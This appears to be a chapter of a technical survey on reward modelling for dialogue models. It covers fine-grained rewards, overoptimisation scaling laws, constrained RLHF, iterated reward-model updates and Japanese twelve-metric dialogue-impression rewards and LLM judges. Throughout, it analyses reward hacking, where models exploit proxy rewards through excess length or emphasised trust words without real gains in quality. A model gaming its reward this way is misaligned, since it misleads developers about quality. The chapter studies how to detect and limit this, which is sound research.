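Sparrow received its reward at the end of a reply, with no indication of which part had earned it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave rewards along the way. Their task was to answer a question in several sentences using supplied passages. Workers marked the errors in each answer, and the team trained three reward models on the marks:

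| Reward model | What it scores | When it gives a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | After each part of a sentence |
| Factuality | False or unverifiable claims | After each sentence |
| Completeness | Missing information | At the end of the answer |

The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

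The symbol $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 when token $t$ is the last token of segment $j$ for reward model $k$, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore includes each segment's score, multiplied by a fixed weight $w_k$, only at the segment's last token. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token $a_t$ given the text before it, $s_t$.

In the team's example, someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The answer begins with a false sentence, that it takes longer, and continues with a true one, that water boils at a lower temperature there. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which lowers the probability of both sentences. With separate rewards, both sentences get 0.3 for relevance, but the false one gets −0.5 for factuality and the true one gets 0.5.

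Workers took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare answers, and they agreed with one another more when marking errors. In both human and automatic evaluations, the model trained on the three rewards made fewer errors of every type than one trained on overall preferences. Changing the rewards' weights changed the model's behaviour, and the team found that the three rewards competed with one another.

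A separate experiment on toxic language tested the effect of reward timing. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with either a single reward for the whole text or a reward after each sentence for the change in toxicity. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward, so the two versions differed only in when the reward arrived. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 and 9.77 respectively. The toxicity scores come from the same program that supplied the reward, so they show that training was more efficient, not that people would find the text less toxic. The method has less to offer for chat, where replies are often only one sentence long.

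### Measuring overoptimisation

Training can still overoptimise a reward that is divided into parts, because each part can be inaccurate. Finding when this begins would take a very large number of human judgements, since people would have to rate the model's replies repeatedly during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing human labellers with a reward model. The model had 6 billion parameters and was built for OpenAI's InstructGPT assistant, and they treated its score as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

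They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, the team used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

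The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the force that eventually reverses it. They have different values for the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{PPO}} = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

If the curves continue to hold, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and about 2.7 times the peak distance for PPO. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from more would give worse results on average.

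The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer who saw only the proxy score would have had no warning of the decline. The team chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

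The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the original, but at any given distance from the original, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality falls

Random error in a reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among replies with high proxy scores, some are truly good and others were lucky. The expected gain in true quality is then only a fraction of the gain in the proxy score:

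$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, quality rises by half as much as the proxy score, so a 2-point gain in the score brings a 1-point gain in quality.

Quality falls only when a pattern that held in the reward model's training data breaks down. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers in the data are usually better, so the proxy learns to score them higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops helping. The team thinks failures of this kind caused most of the decline, and in other experiments it had seen models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

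These experiments measured the gap between two reward models. In practice, reward models learn from people, who disagree with one another and sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out this additional source of error. Their prompts were instructions for an assistant, so we can't tell from the curves where the naturalness of a conversation would peak.

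### How much of a learned reward is length and relevance

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reproduce the effect of a learned reward with a few simple formulas. Their gold model was StarlingRM-34B, a strong open reward model. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on combinations of three measures:

- **Length:** the number of words divided by 100.
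- **Non-repetition:** the share of three-word sequences in the answer that are distinct.
- **Relevance:** how closely the answer matches the question, according to a program built for text search.

They multiplied the measures instead of adding them, so that a low value for one would limit the benefit of the others. For example, a 300-word answer might have a non-repetition score of 0.5, and a 180-word answer with no repetition a score of 1. With length counted in hundreds of words, the longer answer scores higher if the two measures are added (3.5 to 2.8), but the shorter one scores higher if they are multiplied (1.8 to 1.5).

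The final version used all three measures for open questions, such as how to make a good first impression. For questions with a definite answer, it replaced length and relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions into these two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

During training, the team regularly checked whether the formula and the gold model's score rose together. The correlations below are rank correlations, where 1 means that the two scores always moved in the same direction:

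| Reward | Correlation with gold score | Tokens per answer | Relevant sentences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | 126 | 85.9% | 15.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% | 16.9% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% | 23.2% |
| Different formulas for the two kinds of question | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% | 23.4% |
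| StarlingRM-34B itself | – | 220 | 85.3% | 29.1% |

The length reward raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it, while the length score kept rising. Rewarding relevance alone also failed. The combination worked much better. Its parts resemble the rewards for new information and coherence that Li, Monroe and colleagues wrote by hand in 2016.

The correlation of 0.99 shows that the two scores rose together over one training run, not that the formula could replace the learned reward model. On RewardBench, the formula scored the better of two answers higher only 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for StarlingRM-34B. Training directly on StarlingRM-34B also gave a higher win rate than training on the formula. The simple measures explain much, but not all, of what training on a learned reward does.

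GPT-4 determined the win rates by comparing the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers. On another test, Vicuna-Bench, GPT-4 gave the length-trained model a win rate of 67.5% against the untuned model, even though training on length had lowered the gold score. This matters for chatbots because every reward in the table, including the learned one, made answers much longer. An answer of more than 200 tokens may suit a question about learning a language, but would be an odd reply to a friend who says they had a bad day.

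### Two rewards and their proxy points

When a model is trained on several rewards, each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in conversation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They had GPT-2 read a short stretch of conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts of human conversations, and write the next turn. They used about 35,000 turns for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

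The model received two rewards, both based on comparing its turn with the real one in the transcript. The first is METEOR, a machine translation metric that measures how well the words match and gives credit for synonyms and similar phrasing. The second, the intent reward, uses a trained classifier that sorts turns into types, such as informing or asking a question. It is 1 if the two turns are of the same type and 0 otherwise.

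To judge the results, the team combined six other automatic metrics into an evaluation score:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}+\frac{z_1+z_2+z_3}{3}\right)$$

The metrics $x_1$ to $x_3$ (SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU) measure overlap with the real turn. $z_1$ to $z_3$ measure variety, two using three-word sequences and one using the length of the longest reply. The team rescaled each metric to a 0–1 range before averaging.

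The researchers first trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty and five runs for each reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward value where the evaluation score peaked the "proxy point".

To find the best combination of the two rewards, they plotted the evaluation score from all the runs against METEOR and intent and fitted a curved surface to the points. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, values that differed from the separate proxy points. This peak was predicted from the fitted surface, and no run had reached it.

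An invented example shows why the joint and separate points can differ. Suppose that quality depends on two rewards, $a$ and $b$, as follows:

$$Q = 3a+3b-a^2-b^2+ab$$

If $b$ stays at 0, quality peaks at $a=1.5$, and by symmetry the separate proxy point for $b$ is also 1.5. But the last term makes raising one reward more useful when the other is high, so the joint peak is at $a=b=3$, where quality is 9, compared with 6.75 when both rewards are at 1.5. If the last term were $-ab$, the joint peak would be at $a=b=1$, and aiming for 1.5 would overshoot. In the real experiment the rewards were also correlated, so training on one changed the other. The separate proxy point for intent therefore depended on the METEOR values that occurred during the intent runs.

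### Deriving weights that change during training

A fixed weighted sum can't hold both rewards at their proxy points, because it continues to reward increases beyond them. Moskovitz and colleagues turned the proxy points into constraints instead. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average value of reward $i$ for a dialogue model $\pi$, and let $\theta_i$ be its proxy point. One version of the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; v_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)\ge\theta_i \text{ for each } i$$

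where $v_0$ is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model. This reverses the usual roles. Instead of getting as much reward as possible at an acceptable distance, the aim is to reach a set amount of reward while changing the model as little as possible.

With the self-adjusting multipliers described earlier, known as Lagrange multipliers and written $\mu_i$ here, the constraints become part of the objective:

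$$L(\pi,\mu)=v_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\big(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big),\qquad \mu_i\ge0$$

Training adjusts the dialogue model to maximise $L$ and the weights to minimise it. If intent is below its proxy point, its bracket is negative, so increasing its weight lowers $L$, and training increases the weight. Above the proxy point, training decreases the weight.

The slope of $L$ with respect to $\mu_i$ is $v_i-\theta_i$. Moving a small step $\eta$ against the slope gives the update

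$$\mu_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu_i+\eta(\theta_i-v_i)\big)$$

With a proxy point of 0.48 and a step size of 0.5, an intent score of 0.40 raises the weight by 0.04, and a score of 0.52 lowers it by 0.02. The dialogue model's side of the problem is simpler. While the weights stay fixed, the terms $\mu_i\theta_i$ are constants, so what remains to maximise is

$$v_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i v_i(\pi)$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum, and PPO can train on it without other changes.

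In practice, the weights could grow too large and make training unstable, so the team squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1. With two rewards, the weight on closeness to the original model was 2 minus the sum of the two reward weights. If both rewards were far below their proxy points and had weights of 0.9, closeness had a weight of 0.2. Once both reward weights had dropped to 0.1, the weight on closeness was 1.8.

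The team also tried requiring each reward to equal its proxy point exactly, which let the weights range from −1 to 1. A negative weight trains the model to lower a reward that has exceeded its proxy point, while a weight of zero only stops training the model to raise it.

### Comparing the constrained methods

The team compared five methods:

| Method | Aim of training |
|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL divergence |
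| PPO-SAT | Both rewards as near as possible to their proxy points, with fixed weights |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, with neither reward above its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Least change to the model, with both rewards at or above their proxy points |
| ξ-PPO | Least change to the model, with both rewards exactly at their proxy points |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the two methods that minimised change, reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. With μ-PPO, intent kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did worse, probably because its weights swung back and forth. Its objective was to maximise the same rewards that its constraints held down.

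To make the comparison fair, the team allowed ten preliminary runs for choosing the fixed weights of PPO and PPO-SAT, the same number it had used to find the proxy points. When it trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its evaluation score better than PPO. Fixed weights chosen for one run length may not suit a longer run.

Setting the targets 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10% higher led the model to overoptimise. The joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones, which supports the team's claim that developers should look for the limits of several rewards together.

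Finding the proxy points requires ten preliminary runs, which together with the final run take about 1.4 million training steps. The team therefore tested a method that searches for the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps. It starts with three pairs of targets, trains the model to reach each pair, and measures the evaluation score for each. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats. This gave strong results, although one search settled on a good pair of targets instead of the best. The range of achievable targets was small, which made the search easier than it would be with twelve rewards.

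### What the evaluation score did not measure

No person rated these replies. Moskovitz and colleagues state that they chose the six metrics to make the evaluation score rise and then fall as both rewards increased, not to model human preferences. The rise and fall is therefore partly a product of the design and does not show when people would begin to find the replies less natural. The experiment does show that constraints can keep two rewards near a known peak.

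Half of the evaluation score is also higher when a response overlaps more with a single human reply, even though a conversation can continue naturally in many ways. A similar metric had already failed in the 2018 chatbot competition.

The paper's sample replies, which the team picked at random, show how little the score reveals about the conversation itself. In one conversation, a speaker has said that they really wanted to get into New York University and didn't. The person in the transcript replied that they were sorry to hear it. PPO's reply began "What were you trying to hide", and ξ-PPO, the best method, produced "What did you do?" In another, a doctor has told a patient that an examination is necessary. The patient should speak next, but ξ-PPO wrote a question from the doctor about a fever. These samples are too few to rank the methods by, but none of the three model replies would pass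 for natural conversation.

### Steadier weights and better limits

Changing the weights during training can make rewards oscillate around their targets. A weight grows while its reward is below target and is still large when the reward reaches the target, so the reward overshoots. The weight then shrinks, and the reward falls below target again. In theory, the average over the whole run can settle at the right values even if the model never does, but this is little help to a developer, who has to release a single model.

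The simplest case is a game in which one side chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. With simultaneous steps of size 0.5, starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$, the values move to $(1,-0.5)$ and then $(0.75,-1)$. They circle the solution and get further away with each step.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proposes a remedy that updates each reward's weight using a prediction of the next step. In the practical version, the update uses twice the reward's current shortfall minus its previous one. If the shortfall has gone from 0.08 to 0.05, the weight is updated as if it were already 0.02, so the weight's growth slows before the reward reaches its target. The paper proves that under certain assumptions the final model approaches the solution, not just the average over training.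 The theory describes real language models only approximately, and for them the paper guarantees that the final model ends up near the solution.

The paper tested the new method on a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for helpfulness and a limit on harm. The researchers chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, and the new method scored better on both helpfulness and safety. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, so the test shows that the weights were steadier but not that people would prefer the replies.

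Even with perfectly steady weights, a limit on the proxy reward alone can't identify the point at which quality starts to fall, because two models can earn the same proxy reward with very different replies. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. The constraint held the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing.

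Dai and colleagues instead limited training to replies similar to those the reward model had learned from. They trained the reward model both to score replies and to predict the next token in its own training data. If the dialogue model uses a token that this prediction rules out, training gives that token the lowest possible value. In their experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar replies but only 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones.

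With this method, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three sizes of proxy and ended higher than with any of the five methods it was compared with. It also let the dialogue model move further from the original than a KL penalty could safely allow. The experiments used only one reward at a time, and the paper names using several as a next step. The method can't correct a reward model that misjudges familiar replies, for example because its raters liked flattery.

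### Collecting new judgements

Developers can also update the reward model itself. They collect judgements on the tuned model's latest replies, retrain the reward model on them, and tune again. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$, and the constants stay the same in each round, the gold score should rise by

$$\beta d\log k$$

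compared with a single round over the same distance. The logarithm means that each extra round helps less. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$, a third adds $0.41\beta d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\beta d$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using four rounds, small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. With a single round, the gold score collapsed once the language model had moved far from the original. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the model had moved that far. The gains flattened after about three rounds, broadly as the formula suggests, and some overoptimisation remained.

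Training each new reward model on all the judgements collected so far worked better than training it on only the latest judgements or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Averaging successive reward models' scores was no better than using the newest model alone, although combining them helped more when the models were larger.

The starting point for each round also made a big difference. Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that each round continues from where the last one stopped. This was the riskiest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, because each round was long enough for the model to overoptimise. Its replies became less varied, and later rounds with better reward models could not reverse this. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable option, even though it discarded the previous round's tuning.

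## Building one reward model for twelve impressions of a conversation, 2021 to 2026

Most reward models of the early 2020s scored single answers. But people form an impression of the whole conversation, and may find a chatbot attentive or cold even if no single reply stood out. Yoshida and colleagues set out to build a reward model for these dialogue impressions. Their training data came from an earlier study in which people filled in a questionnaire after each conversation with a chatbot.

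### The questionnaire

In *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems*, Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues (2021) compared 25 versions of a Japanese chatbot to see how training data affects users' impressions. The largest had 1.6 billion parameters. The team started with models trained on replies to tweets and trained them further on three kinds of conversation, in which people played a persona, discussed an emotional situation, or talked about their favourite things.

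Each of 32 crowdworkers had one text conversation with every version. Both sides took 15 turns and then exchanged a farewell, which makes 32 turns. The worker then rated 13 statements from 0 ("completely disagree") to 10. This design gives 800 conversations, although Yoshida and colleagues count 1,600 in the dataset they used. They left out a statement about being absorbed in the dialogue and kept the other twelve, given here in slightly simplified wording:

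| Metric | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agency | The system spoke from its own point of view |
| Attentiveness | The system took an interest in me and actively tried to talk with me |
| Consistency | What the system said was consistent and coherent |
| Ease | It was easy to keep the conversation going |
| Empathetic | I could empathise with what the system said |
| Emotion | The system seemed to have feelings |
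| Enjoyability | I enjoyed talking with the system |
| Humanness | The system's replies were human-like and natural |
| Personality | I could sense the system's personality |
| Respeak | I want to talk with this system again |
| Topic | The system had something it wanted to talk about |
| Trust | What the system said seemed trustworthy |

Some of the names are misleading. "Empathetic" measures whether the user could empathise with the system, not whether the system showed any understanding of the user. "Trust" measures whether the system seemed trustworthy, so a confident falsehood could earn a high rating.

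The ratings also showed that users can like a chatbot less even when its perplexity is lower. Sugiyama and colleagues gave some chatbots extra information from their training sets, such as a persona or a description of the emotional situation. This lowered perplexity at all four model sizes. But the average rating fell from 4.91 to 3.38 for the persona chatbot and from 5.06 to 3.20 for the emotional one, because each kept saying nearly the same thing.

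### From ratings to a reward model

The reward model uses the regression design described earlier. From a conversation $C$, the system's reply $R$ and a metric $E$, it predicts a rating:

$$\hat S = w\cdot h(C,R,E)+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent this input, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the added linear layer. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared error. One model learned all twelve metrics, so each conversation supplied twelve examples. Yoshida and colleagues trained the model for ten passes over 80% of the conversations, used 10% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 10%, about 160 conversations.

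They fine-tuned two open Japanese models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and compared them with two models that were prompted but not trained on the ratings, an open model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the workers' ratings.

| Evaluator | Range over twelve metrics | Empathetic | Humanness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, prompted | −0.15 to 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – |
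| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.18 to 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The open model has no figure for trust because it gave every conversation the same score. It did so even though the team used a method that allows fine distinctions. A Japanese version of the paper, 吉田, 水上 and colleagues (2025), *LLMを用いた対話印象評価による対話システム学習とその分析*, explains that the score was based on the model's probability $P(i)$ for each possible rating $i$:

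$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

Dividing by 11 squeezes the scores into a range from 0 to 0.91 but leaves their order, and therefore the correlations, unchanged.

### Why the accuracy may not carry over to tuning

A correlation of 0.89 is very high for predicting how much one person trusted a chatbot. Part of it may come from how the data was collected. Every worker talked to every chatbot, and Yoshida and colleagues do not report keeping any workers or chatbots out of the training data. If they split the conversations at random, the reward model could learn that one chatbot repeats itself and gets low ratings, or that a worker with a certain writing style rates every chatbot highly.

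If 40% of the variance in ratings came from differences between chatbots, 30% from differences between workers, and 30% from what happened in the particular conversation, a program that used only the average ratings for each chatbot and worker would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.84$. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the possibility is serious for tuning, because the reward model has to choose between two replies from the same dialogue model to the same user, and the chatbot and worker averages don't help with that choice.

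The replies the reward model scored during tuning also differed from its training data, because they came from newer models with 7 billion parameters, in conversations of four turns instead of 32. In Dai and colleagues' experiments with assistants, a reward model was much less accurate on unfamiliar replies, which suggests that such a change could matter. Yoshida and colleagues measured their reward model's accuracy only on the older, longer conversations.

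### Prompted judges since GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. Even when it was current, ChatGPT did better on the easier task of scoring single replies. In *ChatGPTを用いた日本語対話応答の多面的自動評価*, 寺内, 加藤 and colleagues had it score Japanese replies on six criteria, and its scores correlated with people's scores nearly as well as different people's scores correlated with each other. But in the 2026 journal version of the twelve-metric study, Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano still argue that prompting even today's best models rarely gives an accurate reward for a whole conversation. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, 吉田 (2026), *Modeling LLM-based Dialogue Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Response Generation*, continues this research.

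Tests against participants' own ratings mostly support that view. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey. The best of four LLM judges reached a correlation of 0.32 with a measure of success based on the survey. It identified the better conversation 93.6% of the time when one was among the most successful and the other among the least, but picking the longer transcript worked 83.2% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70%, and picking the longer transcript worked 61.3% of the time. Asking the judges to compare two conversations directly did not help, and two of them picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. All four were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so a stronger model might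 do better.

Fine-tuning does not always beat prompting. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which students chatted with current chatbots for about 15 turns and rated ten impressions. Programs with fewer than 13 billion parameters then had to predict the ratings. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters, came first with an average correlation of 0.168. One team's entries included regression models fine-tuned on ratings, but its best average was 0.150. The baseline's score is inflated because the organisers ignored minus signs when averaging. With the signs kept, its average is 0.12. Its correlation was 0.38 for the overall quality of the conversation, but only 0.06 for empathy and −0.11 for trust.

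The competition was harder than the test by Yoshida and colleagues in that its development and test data differed. The 185 development conversations dated from 2023 and early 2024, while the 120 test conversations were from late 2024 and partly involved other chatbots. All the automatic methods favoured one of these chatbots, Mistral, which students ranked significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why correlations fell so sharply between development and testing. A similar change occurs whenever developers use a reward model to train a new dialogue model.

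Results against outside raters, who did not take part in the conversations, vary enormously:

- **Speech with several speakers.** *MultiTalk* (2026) reports correlations of 0.84 or more between people's ratings and those of Gemma-4-31B, an open model. The 100 samples came from five systems, so the judge could do well partly by recognising which systems were better overall.
- **Task-based agents.** In *T1-Bench* (2026), which used 60 conversations, the correlations were 0.46 for coherence and 0.53 for helpfulness.
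- **Coding agents.** *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over 360 dialogues it was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.
- **Therapy dialogues.** *StoryMI* (2026) found correlations of 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 for naturalness, empathy and coherence.

A judge that recognises natural dialogue about code may fail to recognise it in therapy, because naturalness there depends more on tone and timing. Some qualities can also be hard to judge whatever the subject. In *SocialPersona* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 30 single replies. Their scores correlated least with human ratings (0.52 to 0.58) on whether a reply engaged with the user's interests, and people also agreed least with one another on that criterion.

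Automated judges can fail even when raters largely agree. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 phone calls about booking or changing a flight, in which callers spoke to a human agent or one of four AI systems. Listeners compared the calls, and an individual listener agreed with the others 86.7% of the time on which agent sounded more human. The best LLM judge agreed with the listeners 67.2% of the time, and a rule of always choosing the shorter call agreed 60.4% of the time. No judge beat that rule at predicting which agent listeners thought had handled the task better.

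### Are twelve scores twelve separate things?

A developer who tunes one model for enjoyability and another for ease may be rewarding much the same replies. In the questionnaire data, 吉田 and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.8 among five metrics: respeak, humanness, ease, enjoyability and empathetic. They suggest that all five contribute to a general impression of the conversation. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.8, a single overall score could account for this share of the variance in the five ratings:

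$$\frac{1+4\times0.8}{5}=0.84$$

The overlap also makes the reward model's accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose the five ratings correlate only because each partly reflects the same overall impression. That impression would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$ with each rating. A program that predicted it perfectly could give each conversation the same score on all five metrics and still achieve a correlation of 0.89 on each. The reward model's correlations for these five were between 0.77 and 0.85, so they don't show that it can distinguish the metrics. A more demanding test would be to predict differences, such as whether a worker rated a conversation higher for enjoyability than for humanness.

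The average scores in Sugiyama and colleagues' study show that the ratings overlap, but only partly. The chatbot trained on conversations about favourite things scored higher than the persona and emotional chatbots on all 13 statements, with or without extra information. But the emotional chatbot with extra information scored 5.00 for topic and only 1.50 for consistency. It seemed to have something to talk about, and kept coming back to it. Without the extra information, it did relatively well on emotion but poorly on attentiveness. The team attributes this to its training conversations, which were only four turns long, so the chatbot learned to offer sympathy but not to develop a topic.

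The statement for humanness combines being human-like with being natural, so a reply that is only one of the two has no obvious rating. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that the other ratings implicitly include naturalness too. The Japanese version gives the examples of emotion and topic, where a reply that showed little of either could still get a high score if it was reasonably natural.

LLM judges also have difficulty keeping criteria separate. 田中 and 小林, in *推論過程の忠実性を担保した大規模言語モデルによる自動評価手法開発への取り組み*, cite research by Hu and colleagues in which models asked to score one criterion wrongly took others into account. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and LLM ratings, with no clear difference between categories, and presents this as evidence that LLM judges are reliable. But people and models would also produce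 this result if both formed a single overall opinion and repeated it for each category.

### What raises the trust score

吉田 and colleagues looked inside the reward model to see which words raised its score for trust, its most accurate metric. They took words that a Japanese emotion dictionary links with trust, and compared their average contribution with that of all tokens. They used three methods:

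| Method | What it estimates | All tokens | Trust words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Effect of a tiny change in the token's numerical representation | 0.034 | −0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | Total effect as the input changes gradually from a neutral one to the real text | 0.500 | 1.462 |
| SHAP | Average effect of including the token | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The methods use different scales, so values can be compared only within each row. Two of the methods give trust words a higher contribution than other tokens, while vanilla gradients give them a lower, negative one. These results are consistent if a trust word raises the score when it appears but strengthening it further would lower the score slightly. But the difference for SHAP is tiny, and the team gives no margins of error.

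The team took the two positive results as a sign that the reward model had learned to reward such words, and expected tuning to produce replies that emphasised them. But if the words themselves raise the reward, a dialogue model can learn to use them more often without becoming more reliable.

### Participants and outsiders

The questionnaire has an important advantage over most evaluations, which is that the people who rated the conversations had taken part in them. Tsuta, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, tested whether outsiders' ratings could take the place of participants'. They used 60 Japanese conversations in which a hidden person played the part of the dialogue system. The participant and five outsiders had each rated every turn by the hidden person from 1 to 7, according to how positive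 an impression it made. The team then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the participants' ratings:

| Ratings used for training | Label identifying the participant | Correlation with participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average | No | 0.14 |
| Outsiders' average | Yes | 0.14 |
| Participants' own | No | 0.17 |
| Participants' own | Yes | 0.50 |

Switching to participants' ratings barely helped until the model was also given the participant's identity. Some of the improvement may reflect how generously each person rates more than what they like. Parts of every conversation were in both the training and the test data, so the model could learn that one person mostly gives 6s and another mostly gives 3s. A reward model that could identify the 32 crowdworkers from their writing could use the same shortcut.

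Tsuta and colleagues also tried learning from behaviour, by predicting whether users of X (formerly Twitter) would answer a message. Their model was right 67% of the time without user labels and 75% with a label for each user. Two members of the research group then rated how willing they would be to answer various replies in their own past conversations. For replies written by people, the scores of the model with user labels correlated with the two members' ratings at 0.72 and 0.58. For replies written by dialogue systems, which a reward model has to score, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.07, slightly worse than without the labels. Two raters are too few for firm conclusions.

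Outsiders also disagree with each other. In *対話データにおける個人の評価傾向の違いの分析*, 亀山 and 駒谷 found low correlations between individual raters of the same dialogues, who cared about different criteria. A reward model trained on squared error learns to predict the average rating. If half of users would rate a conversation 3 and the other half 9, its best prediction is 6, which none of them would give. It can do better only if the conversation shows which kind of user is talking.

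Yoshida and colleagues used an outside rater instead of conversation participants to evaluate their tuned dialogue models. The reward reflected the impressions of people who had chatted with a system for 32 turns. The rater read short dialogues in which one crowdworker had written both sides, then judged the next reply.

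## What tuning on the twelve scores did to naturalness, 2025

Yoshida and colleagues used their reward model to tune two dialogue models, then had the rater judge how natural the new replies were. They concluded that tuning had improved both naturalness and the targeted impressions, but their published figures support this for only one of the models. For the other, DPO left naturalness roughly unchanged and PPO lowered it.

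### Forty-eight runs, one score each

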